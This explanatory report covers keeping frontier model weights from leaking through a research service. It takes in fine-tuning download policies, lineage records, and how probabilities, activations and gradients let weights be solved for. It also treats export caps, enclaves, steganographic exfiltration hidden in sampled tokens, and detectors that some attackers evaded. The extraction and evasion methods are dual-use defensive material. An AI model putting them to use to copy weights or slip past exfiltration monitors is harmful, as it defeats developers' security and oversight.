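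For most custom losses, the sandbox looks like the best default, with a list of permitted operations for any code that runs in the model's own process. Review should be reserved for code that must touch the weights, such as new optimisers. That code should also run in an enclave, so that a reviewer's mistake alone isn't enough to leak the weights.

### What commercial services let customers take

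Commercial practice mostly depends on whether the base model is open. Thinking Machines lets Tinker customers download an adapter through an expiring link (*Downloading Weights*) and run it in their own environment (*Service Terms of Use*). Together AI's *Download model* documents a similar call that returns a compressed fine-tuned model or checkpoint.

Amazon doesn't give customers the Nova models they customise. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, the trained checkpoint goes into a storage bucket that the service manages, and customers can run evaluation jobs on it or use it for inference on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether customers can supply their own encryption key, but Amazon holds the bucket either way. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* adds that customers can't log in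 to the training machine, for security reasons.

Amazon's restrictions still allow a lot of training. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, adapters, full-weight training and continued pre-training. AWS's Nova Forge programme also lets customers train from intermediate checkpoints of Nova models. This is good evidence that a developer could let its own researchers do full-weight training without giving them the trained weights as a file.

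Google handles Gemini similarly. The customer picks an adapter size and the region where Google will deploy the tuned model, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Google stores the tuned model in that region, according to a copy of its *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*.

OpenAI gives customers the right to use their fine-tuned models but not possession of them. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI commits to keeping a fine-tuned model exclusive to the customer who made it. But OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid extracting data except as the APIs permit, and according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Download Fine-Tuned Model to Local PC*, customers can download only the training file.

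Customers who can't download their fine-tuned model depend on the provider to keep running it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Researchers using an internal service that doesn't allow downloads are in the same position, which is another reason for the service to keep old base models until the projects that depend on them have finished.

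### Lineage

To retire fine-tuned models along with their base, OpenAI has to know which base each one came from. A developer needs the same record, called lineage, to protect derived weights. For every adapter, merged checkpoint and distilled copy, the service should store the model it came from, the training data, the code, and the person or agent who asked for it.

Each artefact should start with the protection level of its base model and keep it until a named person decides otherwise. An artefact with several parents should take the highest of their levels. The training data also counts as a parent, because an adapter can reveal information about it. The same rule should apply to distilled copies, which contain none of the original weights but can reproduce much of what the original model does.

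A record can be wrong or missing, especially for files that predate the service. Comparing weights provides a partial check. When Horwitz and colleagues included a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a set made from version 1.5, it differed from the others by a full-rank matrix, while the others differed from one another by low-rank matrices. A developer that finds an unlabelled 240 GB file can subtract each of its known base models from it. If the file is a merged checkpoint, a low-rank difference identifies its parent. Full fine-tuning doesn't leave a low-rank difference, but the right parent should still be by far the closest to the file.

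A fine-tuned model should automatically inherit its base model's protection, but not its safety test results. The inventory in Anthropic's February report shows how easily the two get mixed up. It groups the company's models by category instead of listing them individually. One category, "Other finetuned models", covers models that Anthropic or its customers fine-tuned, and the most capable base model among them was Claude Haiku 4.5. The report describes their capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of the base models and lists their alignment as "Not evaluated".

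Anthropic's reason is that some categories contain many models whose limited abilities or limited use make them low-risk almost regardless of their alignment. That reasoning was fair for small-scale use of Haiku 4.5, which didn't require ASL-3, the stronger of Anthropic's two tiers of protection. Anthropic separately assessed a much more worrying variant, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. But nobody can tell from a category how many fine-tuned models exist or which of them have lost their refusals. A few training examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals without changing its capability estimate.

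Lowering a fine-tuned model's protection level should require testing that model, with its adapter attached, for dangerous capabilities and damaged safeguards. A merged checkpoint should never get a lower level than its base model, whatever the tests find, because anyone who has the checkpoint has the base model too.

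## How outputs, activations and gradients can reveal weights

Even if no weight file leaves the service, everything the service returns depends on the weights. A user with enough results of the right kind can treat those results as equations and solve for some of the weights.

Any attack that recovers all of the example model's weights at two-byte precision has to get about 240 GB of data out of the service. At four bits per weight, as in Kimi K3, it would need 60 GB. The 1,000 text answers in the honesty test came to only 2 MB. Probabilities, activations and gradients are much bulkier, and some of them reveal nearly one weight for every number returned.

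### Token probabilities

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The layers turn the text so far into a final activation *h*, which has 10,000 numbers in the example model. The model then multiplies *h* by an output matrix W, with one row for each of the 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W*h*

Each entry of z is a token's raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

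z has 65,536 entries, but the 10,000 numbers in *h* determine them all, so every z the model can produce lies in a space of at most 10,000 dimensions. Suppose a user collects full score vectors for many different prompts. The first 10,000 will almost certainly be independent, and every later one will be a combination of those. The point at which new vectors stop adding anything is the model's width. Log probabilities work just as well, because they differ from the scores only by one constant per prompt.

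The same vectors reveal the output matrix W in a scrambled form, WG, where G is an unknown 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. Linear algebra alone can't determine G, because WG and the activation G⁻¹*h* produce the same scores as W and *h*. In the example model, the output matrix has 655 million weights, about 0.5% of the total. The 10,000 vectors take up 1.3 GB, the same as the matrix. Returning full probability lists for every token of the honesty test would release 50 times as many vectors as the attack requires.

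Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this works on commercial models. They first tried it on six open models and found the width of five of them to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions. OpenAI's API didn't return full score vectors, but it returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could use the bias to push any token into the top five, and so collect the whole vector a few tokens at a time.

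OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five of its models and confirmed all five widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

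Carlini and colleagues extracted the output matrices of only two models, ada and babbage. After they allowed for G, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen output matrix and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. A model's width is more informative because it is a clue to the size of the whole model.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,096. Their measurements pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they suspected that corrupted outputs had inflated the count, so they picked the nearest conventional size. They also showed that a user who has mapped the space once can recover the full vector of token scores for any new prompt from about as many scores as the model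 is wide. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of requests needed per vector from 25,000 to 800.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding customers to combine biases with log probabilities makes the attack roughly ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop it, because customers who can still set biases can see which token scores highest. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when the API returned log probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

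That paper also examines how much more an attacker could learn. Most models normalise the final activation, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who works out the ellipsoid's shape knows G up to a rotation. This takes about d²/2 outputs for a model of width d, or 50 million for the example model. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, and they extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for the larger model. They carried out the full attack only on a model with a million weights.

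A developer's own researchers don't pay API prices, so computing time would be their only obstacle. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) notes that the computing time is still polynomial, so a better algorithm could reduce it. It also finds that a model's ranking of tokens, without numerical values, is enough to identify the model. Work on the deeper layers is still theoretical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights from outputs in a simplified setting and says no immediate implications are expected.

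Returning only the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities is much safer than returning the full vector, provided that users can't choose which tokens appear. Each new prompt adds 10,000 unknowns, the numbers in its final activation, but gives users only 20 values, so there are always more unknowns than equations. (This count ignores the small amount of information in the fact that those 20 tokens outrank all the others.) The protection disappears if another feature lets users choose the tokens, as logit bias and scoring submitted text both do. A training service like Tinker, for example, returns the probability of every token in text the researcher wrote. OpenAI closed a similar gap in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with an option that echoed their prompt.

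### Activations

The first feed-forward matrix in each layer of the example model turns 10,000 numbers into 40,000. If x is the activation that goes in and y is what comes out, y = Wx. Suppose the service returns both for 10,000 token positions whose inputs are independent. The user puts the inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, and solves

W = YX⁻¹.

The data comes to 10,000 × 50,000 numbers, or 1 GB, and the user can recover 400 million weights (0.8 GB) from it. The second feed-forward matrix has 40,000 inputs, so it requires 40,000 positions and 4 GB of data. Each attention matrix requires 400 MB. Collecting the data separately for every matrix in the model would take about 660 GB, less than three times the size of the weights and a fifteenth of the data used to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A user who can write activations as well as read them needs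 even less data, because they already know the inputs and only have to collect the outputs.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works in practice. Some privacy systems encrypt a model's matrix multiplications but leave the steps between them to the customer's computer because that is much faster. The customer therefore sees the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication. To protect the weights, the systems shuffle these numbers into a different random order each time. Li and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly. Tiny rounding errors made the numbers differ only slightly between runs, so the researchers could match each number to its nearest counterpart in another run, put the numbers in a consistent order and solve for the weights.

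Li and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-70M and GPT-2, at an estimated cost of about a dollar per model. Their copy of GPT-2 initially had a perplexity of 47.9 (lower means better text prediction), against the original's 21.1. At most six minutes of fine-tuning brought it to 21.2. They used 16 times as many vectors as the algebra requires, because nearly identical inputs make the equations very sensitive to rounding. With the same margin, recovering the example model's first feed-forward matrix would take 16 GB of data instead of 1 GB, though varied text should need a smaller margin. Both tested models are tiny, and accuracy fell as the models got bigger.

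Weights are much harder to recover from the residual stream. At a middle layer, the stream is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so a user who reads it sees neither the input nor the output of any single matrix. Reading it again one layer later doesn't give the user a linear equation y = Wx to solve, because between the two readings the model normalises the activation, mixes in information from other tokens through attention, and applies a nonlinear function between the two feed-forward matrices.

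The two ends of the model are exceptions. Before the first layer, the stream is usually the token's row in the embedding table, so reading it for every token gives the whole table. The final activation and the full token probabilities are the input and output of one matrix, so together they give that matrix without the unknown G, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the probabilities. A service that offers residual-stream access should therefore leave out both ends, or at least never combine the final activation with full token probabilities.

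A broker should also be careful about letting users read and write on both sides of a single feed-forward block. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026), of the US standards agency NIST, attacked such a block by feeding it chosen vectors and reading the outputs. They nudged the input slightly in pairs of directions to measure how the output curves. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the rows of the block's first matrix, the curvature of any output is a weighted sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, and only the coefficients change from one output to the next. By comparing 16 of these sums, Hasan and Vassilev could separate the matrices and recover the direction of most rows. The residual connection doesn't hide the rows, because it adds a copy of the input to the output, which doesn't change the curvature.

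On small image classifiers with a width of 64, this took 8,193 queries and closely recovered 87% or 91% of the directions, depending on the activation function. Another 12,000 queries were enough to fit the rest of the block, and the classifier with the rebuilt block agreed with the original more than 92% of the time.

The attack needs 2d² + 1 queries, or about 200 million for a block in the example model. At 20 KB each, the answers would total 4 TB, about 2,500 times the size of the block's weights. Hasan and Vassilev also queried the block after its normalisation step, and their method doesn't yet cover the gated feed-forward blocks that many language models use. The attack is therefore no immediate threat to a frontier model, but it shows that putting a nonlinear function between two matrices doesn't reliably keep them secret.

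### Gradients

A gradient shows how much a score would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to x is w itself, so one request for that gradient returns the weights.

The gradient of one token's score with respect to the final activation is that token's row of the output matrix W. A 20 KB response therefore contains 10,000 weights that can be read directly, with no unknown transformation and no equations to solve. Inside the model, the gradient of a single feed-forward neuron's activation with respect to the block's input is that neuron's row of weights multiplied by a single number. If a service lets researchers take the gradient of any internal value, as newer versions of NNsight do, 40,000 such requests would return the first feed-forward matrix.

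Gradients with respect to the weights reveal the weights less directly. For one token passing through y = Wx, the gradient is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from the layers above. This reveals x up to a scale factor, so a service that returns weight gradients for single tokens also reveals activations it may have meant to hide. Adapter gradients have a similar form and are as large as the adapter, so at rank 32 each training call that returned them would send 1.15 GB.

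The original reconstruction results also used gradients. In 2019, Milli and colleagues studied two-layer networks with ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any input, some neurons are on and the rest are off, and the network's input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the first-layer weight matrix that belong to the neurons that are on. If the input moves until one more neuron switches on, the gradient jumps by a multiple of that neuron's row. Carlini and colleagues credit Milli and colleagues with first showing that gradients are enough to steal a nearly bit-for-bit equivalent of such a network.

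Later attacks estimated gradients from outputs at nearby inputs, so the service didn't have to return them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) computed the ratios of first-layer weights from derivatives and solved systems of equations for deeper layers. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), this took about 312 queries per weight on a network with 210 weights. Even recent attacks are incomplete. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that coverage was 71% to 92% on five networks, partly because some weights never affected the output during the attack.

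Carlini and colleagues explain why none of this worked on production language models. Users can send only whole tokens, so they can't change an input slightly. Language models also contain attention and normalisation, rarely use ReLU, return numbers with limited precision and are vastly larger. An interpretability service removes the first obstacle because researchers need to write arbitrary vectors into the model, and it may also remove the precision limit. Evidence that a public API is safe therefore doesn't show that an internal service with hooks is safe.

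For the example model, the simplest calculations give these amounts of returned data.

| What the service returns | What a user can work out | Data returned |
|---|---|---|
| Full token probabilities | The width, and the output matrix up to an unknown transformation | 1.3 GB |
| Full token probabilities and final activations | The output matrix | 1.5 GB |
| Gradients of token scores with respect to the final activation | The output matrix | 1.3 GB |
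| Input and output of the first feed-forward matrix | That matrix | 1 GB |
| Input and output of the second feed-forward matrix | That matrix | 4 GB |
| Activations on both sides of a feed-forward block, for chosen inputs | Most directions in its first matrix, if the attack scales | 4 TB |
| Residual stream at one middle layer | No single matrix | |

### Imitation without the weights

Distillation trains another model on the protected model's outputs. This requires enough computing power for the training, but not the original weights or architecture. The new model imitates the behaviour those outputs show, and may be much worse at everything else.

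Limits on token probabilities do little to prevent this. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They treated the result as a secret model and trained fresh copies of the original on its outputs. A copy trained on the probabilities of only the likeliest tokens recovered 12% of the improvement, and one trained on the scores for every token recovered 56%. A copy trained on the secret model's written solutions recovered 96%.

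The copies began from the same base as the secret model, which probably helped, and the secret model is tiny. But the most useful material was plain text, which a research service can't withhold. Developers therefore have to use quotas, logs and review of bulk collection to limit distillation, and they shouldn't loosen these controls just because they have restricted access to probabilities.

### Setting the limits

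**Probabilities.** By default, the service can return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, without logit biases, and score a few named answers for multiple-choice tests. The important limit is on how many different tokens a user can score after the same prompt. It should be far below the model's width, because a user who has mapped the output space needs only about as many scores as the width to work out the rest.

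Carlini and colleagues considered a limit of this kind for public APIs and saw several problems. The provider can't base the limit on the model's width, or the limit would reveal the width. It also has to store all users' queries and check them together to catch customers who split their requests among several accounts, which creates privacy risks. An internal service already identifies its users and logs their requests, so it could enforce such a limit more easily. No one has published a test of such a limit against a determined insider.

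Researchers would not see the unlikely tokens. In the mathematics model that Nie and colleagues trained, tokens outside the 20 most likely held about 18% of the probability on average. A researcher who wants to compare two models' complete distributions could ask the server to compute the difference and return a single number.

Rounding does little harm to research, but it is weak protection. When Hasan and Vassilev rounded outputs to four decimal places, the average match between the directions their attack recovered and the true ones fell to 0.33 (a perfect match is 1). It rose to 0.92 when they nudged the inputs by larger amounts. Random noise failed as a defense in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues could still find Llama-7B's width when its weights were stored at four bits instead of sixteen. Adding noise to the scores made the stolen matrix less accurate, but it also made the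 scores less useful. The main benefit of rounding is that it makes each answer smaller, so researchers can get more answers under a limit on total data.

The service can offer the residual stream at middle layers and refuse requests for both the inputs and outputs of any one matrix. For gradients, it can restrict the score to output tokens and return one attribution number per layer and position instead of the gradient vector. Researchers who study individual neurons or attention heads would need approval or a weight enclave. The algebra for recovering a single matrix is solid, and Li and colleagues confirmed it in practice. Sharing the residual stream seems safe mainly because no good attack is known, and nobody has tested this at frontier scale.

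**Aggregation on the server.** Returning a trained probe or an average greatly reduces the amount of data returned, but researchers can no longer look through the raw activations when a result seems odd. Averages can still reveal a weight matrix. If y = Wx holds for every token, it also holds for the average x and the average y, so 10,000 different averages are as good as 10,000 tokens for recovering W. A minimum group size doesn't help much, since a user can request the total for 1,000 tokens, then for 999 of them, and subtract to get the value for the remaining token. Aggregation is useful because it lets the service set a low limit on returned data without stopping most research.

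The service needs a cumulative limit on exports for each person, project and model, as well as a daily limit. If each user could export 100 MB a day with no cumulative limit, one user could take the data for a feed-forward matrix in ten days, and 100 users working together could collect the full 660 GB in about two months. If the service stopped exporting a model's activations, gradients and probabilities once they totaled 60 GB, no group of users could take a complete four-bit copy through those channels, whatever method they used. A thief with most of the weights might be able to repair the rest with some training, so a cautious developer would set the limit well below 60 GB.

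This limit would be tight. Shared among 100 researchers, 60 GB is 600 MB each, or 30,000 activations for the life of the model. One approved export of a million activations would use a third of the total. But the limit relies on counting data, not on assumptions about which attacks exist. The service should count data from fine-tuned versions toward the base model's total, because they share nearly all their weights and an attacker can combine what several of them reveal, as with merged checkpoints. A limit on total network traffic is a useful backup but can't distinguish activations from ordinary files.

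The counter itself needs protection. In *Beyond Attestation* (2026), Das, an independent inventor, proposes keeping sensitive results inside the protected system until a check confirms that the requester may send that amount to that destination. The check deducts the amount from a budget before anything leaves. The design keeps the running total where restarting the service or restoring an old copy of it can't reset the count. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and describes an architecture rather than a tested system. Das also warns that a limit on the main interface does little if the same data can leave through debugging tools, telemetry or shared storage.

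## Enclaves that run approved code next to the weights

Weight enclaves are meant for experiments that need to run their own code next to the weights, such as training a new kind of sparse autoencoder or testing a new optimiser.

### The SL5 standard

The most detailed public design is version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. Security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies contributed to it, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

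The draft assumes attackers with the strength of about 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for developers close to automating their own AI research. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Under the draft, a developer does its sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the models that need SL5 protection and every system that reads their weights, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Less dangerous models run elsewhere on the isolated network.

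An enclave runs only programs on its approved list. To get on the list, code has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. The draft also prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher can't experiment in a notebook next to the weights.

AI-written experiments run on confined, low-privilege machines in the wider network. The model that writes an experiment may run in an enclave and send its code out as text. The experiment can train small models or query a protected model through an API, but it can't load the protected weights. This suits a lot of automated research. An agent still has to wait for approval, like anyone else, before trying a new interpretability method on the protected model. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

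### One interpretability job, from draft to result

Suppose the researcher suspects that the fine-tuned honesty model detects its mistakes before it starts to apologise, and that a new kind of sparse autoencoder could find where in the model this happens. The draft gives no worked example, but a job that followed its rules might go like this.

1. The researcher writes the training code on the wider network and tries it on a small model that doesn't need an enclave. An AI agent can help and can test its own variants there.
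2. The researcher submits the code with a list of everything it will output. Testers check, among other things, that it can't copy weights into its results. They sign the version they tested.
3. The enclave checks the signature before it starts the job, and the accelerators check the signature on each piece of code they load.
4. The job runs the honesty model on 500 million tokens of text and trains the autoencoder as it goes. None of the 10 TB of activations leave the enclave.
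5. The job outputs the training error and some example sentences for the 200 entries that best distinguish honest answers from evasive ones. This is about 1 MB.
6. The 4 GB autoencoder stays inside, where the researcher can query it through an approved tool.

The researcher gets the finding, but more slowly. With direct access to the weights, fixing a crash takes a minute. In the enclave, each fix needs testing and a new signature. If that takes a day and the code fails three times at full scale, the experiment is delayed by three days. Trying the code on a small model first will catch most bugs, though not the ones that depend on model size.

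Testers could save time by approving a program that reads its settings from a file. The researcher could then change the learning rate or dictionary size without a new signature. But the more the file can express, the closer it comes to being unreviewed code.

### How much data the cap lets out

Hardware on the enclave's outgoing link limits how fast data can leave. Even an attacker who controls every program inside can't exceed the limit, whether or not anyone notices the attack. The limit also covers debugging output and telemetry, as long as they use the same link.

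If stealing the example model should take at least a year, the cap is

240 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.6 kB per second,

about the speed of a dial-up modem. A 2 TB model would allow about 63 kB per second. These are illustrations, because the draft leaves the actual thresholds open.

At 7.6 kB per second, these results would take the following times to leave the enclave if nothing else used the link.

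| Result | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 20 KB | 3 seconds |
| Output of the autoencoder job | 1 MB | 2 minutes |
| The 1,000 answers in the honesty test | 2 MB | 4 minutes |
| The same answers with the 20 likeliest tokens at each step | 40 MB | 1.5 hours |
| Rank-32 adapter | 1.15 GB | 42 hours |
| Text of a billion-token evaluation | 4 GB | 6 days |
| A million activations | 20 GB | 30 days |

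Ordinary text is a bigger problem than the first few rows suggest. One batched copy of the example model generates 3,200 tokens a second, or about 13 kB, which exceeds the cap. A project that generates 10 million tokens a day sends 40 MB, so the link could carry about 16 such projects.

A public service sends out far more data. Greenblatt (2024), in *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, starts from Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. If a tenth came from GPT-4, that model generated about two trillion tokens in six months, or roughly 500 kB per second uncompressed. That is eight times the cap for a 2 TB model.

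Thiergart and colleagues therefore say the cap works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. The example model meets this condition when used for a modest amount of internal research, but not when used for a popular product.

Greenblatt gives a reason to expect the condition to hold for a developer's best model. If people wanted vastly more tokens from the model than it was trained on, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training a larger one. Under a common rule for dividing a training budget, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the number of tokens it generates might be in the same range as its number of weights. The argument is weaker for smaller models built for cheap mass use. Greenblatt later added that the approach looked somewhat less compelling because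 developers, particularly OpenAI, had moved toward smaller models. The example model is about the size Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

The draft suggests that developers stay under the cap by leaving out the model's reasoning, adding up results inside the enclave, and having the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model then carries out on the wider network. For the honesty test, the grading program could run in the enclave and return 1,000 scores.

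Text also compresses well. In Greenblatt's scheme, copies of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, run on both sides of the boundary and predict what the protected model will write. The enclave only needs to send enough to correct the predictions. In a small test on open models, this took less than one bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for plain text. At one bit per token, the 7.6 kB link could carry the output of 19 batched copies of the example model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a more extreme version, in which the most capable model only answers questions in a few bits and a weaker gateway model writes the full reply.

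An attacker can compress the weights, so the cap needs a margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this threat. At four bits per weight, an attacker could extract the example model in three months instead of a year.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

An attacker who controls the inference server can leak the weights without sending a recognisable file, by choosing among plausible next tokens so that the choices encode pieces of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting outgoing data, checking the replies themselves, and requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request.

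The check works because the server draws its tokens from a known random seed. A second machine can repeat the draw and look for tokens that don't match. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a version that can run after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. On four models, this version quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed. Some attackers who used the seed escaped detection for 250 replies by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

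Leaks this slow are nearly useless for stealing the weights through one copy of the model. At 0.03 bits per token, a batched copy leaks 12 bytes a second, so leaking 240 GB would take more than 600 years. A thousand copies would take under eight months, so a large service also needs the cap. Neither measure protects small secrets such as a 32-byte encryption key, which one copy would leak in three seconds.

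### Anthropic's egress limits

In May 2025 Anthropic put a weaker version of the cap into use by limiting how fast data could leave the environments that hold its weights. This was one of more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called these egress limits preliminary, and in its fuller report described them as more experimental than the other controls it had picked out.

Anthropic's limits rely on detecting the theft. The company's security systems can detect unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. The company hoped to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its other security would find it very difficult to take a model's weights before being caught. The SL5 cap is meant to hold even if detection fails, and it sits inside a network with no outside connection. Anthropic presented its limits as a step toward such isolated networks, in case they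 become necessary.

The work has already had a side benefit, because Anthropic had to find out where data was leaving its systems, and why, before it could set any limit.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections also don't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, only staff who have no access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders to include anyone who can request even temporary access to those systems. That includes researchers whose jobs load checkpoints.

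### Confidential computing

A cap does not stop an intruder or administrator on the same machine from reading the weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area that no other software on the machine can read, including the operating system.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to run a language model this way. In outline, the process has five steps.

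1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A program starts in the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the program and the software beneath it, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint together with a temporary public key that belongs to the program. This signed statement is the attestation.
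4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its approved list. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights key so that only this program can read it, and sends it over.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

Some accelerators have their own protected area. The safest arrangement decrypts the weights only there, and the main processor passes along encrypted data. The main processor can also decrypt the weights in its own protected area and encrypt them again for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no protected area, engineers can attach it to the main processor's. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't airtight.

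The basic technology exists. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working example that a Stanford group built with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 accelerator. Before sending a prompt, the user's computer checks that both chips are genuine and in confidential mode, and that the server is running the software whose fingerprint the group published. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service in which an independent Intel system does the checking. Both examples mainly protect the user's data, but the same steps can protect weights.

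Encryption also reduces the secret that must be protected from 240 GB of weights to a small key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that developers can keep encrypted weights in less secure storage, and a thief who copied them from there would need only the key, which is too small for a bandwidth cap to stop. An SL5 enclave should therefore keep even the encrypted files inside, and researchers' code should never be able to read the key. If the key service belongs to a cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the access rules and decrypt everything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the keys to stay in the protected area.

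Enclaves suit inference much better than research. An inference program loads whatever model it receives, so engineers can audit it carefully and rarely change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training, fine-tuning and interpretability out of their paper's scope. Research code changes constantly, and attestation proves only which code is running, so the people who approve the code have to judge whether it is safe. Enclaves also disable breakpoints and performance counters, which researchers normally use to find out why a job is slow or wrong.

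Old approvals are also a danger. If an approved program turns out to have a flaw, an attacker can load it and use it to reach the decrypted weights, unless the key service has stopped accepting it. An inference team has only a few versions to track, but a research enclave could easily accumulate hundreds of approved programs a month, so each approval should expire when the job it covers ends.

Testers read the source code, but the enclave runs the compiled program, so someone who compromised the machine that compiles it could add instructions that no tester saw. Two parties can guard against this by compiling the same source independently and comparing the results.

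### What current chips lack

Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps between commercial accelerators and what SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected area, so the accelerator can't defend itself if that area fails. Manufacturers also don't promise security against physical attacks. The draft calls for accelerators that control their own memory, encrypt the links between chips and resist tampering.

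The hardest gap for research is that individually approved operations can be combined to leak the weights. If one operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block to the main processor, each is harmless in its normal place, but an attacker who controls the main processor could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Checking signatures one operation at a time won't catch this. An approved list of operations for interpretability has the same weakness.

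The draft describes two possible fixes. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator's own firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence. The second fix is to fuse a whole computation into a single program and verify that it can't leak data, either alone or together with other approved programs. Developers could build the second without waiting for chip makers, but it may be complicated. Both fixes suit a computation that stays the same for months. Thiergart and colleagues list their feasibility for training, fine-tuning and interpretability as an open question.

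Support also varies by manufacturer. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 newsletter article by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPU accelerators did not yet offer confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs models on TPUs as well as Amazon and Nvidia chips, so it couldn't have relied on one vendor's features on all its machines. A developer that wants better features has to ask for them years ahead, while the chip maker is still designing the hardware.

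Better chips would still leave some risks. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory-access patterns, attacks by people with deep physical access, and information leaked through the size and timing of messages. According to Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, researchers have demonstrated side-channel and physical attacks on the protected areas of CPUs.

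### Anthropic's mock secure research environment

The draft standard doesn't estimate how much an enclave would slow research down. To find out, Anthropic proposed in February 2026 to build a mock secure research environment, a very small-scale simulation of its main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly limited remote connections. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company chose the project in April and planned to finish the first phase, an inventory of components with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May.

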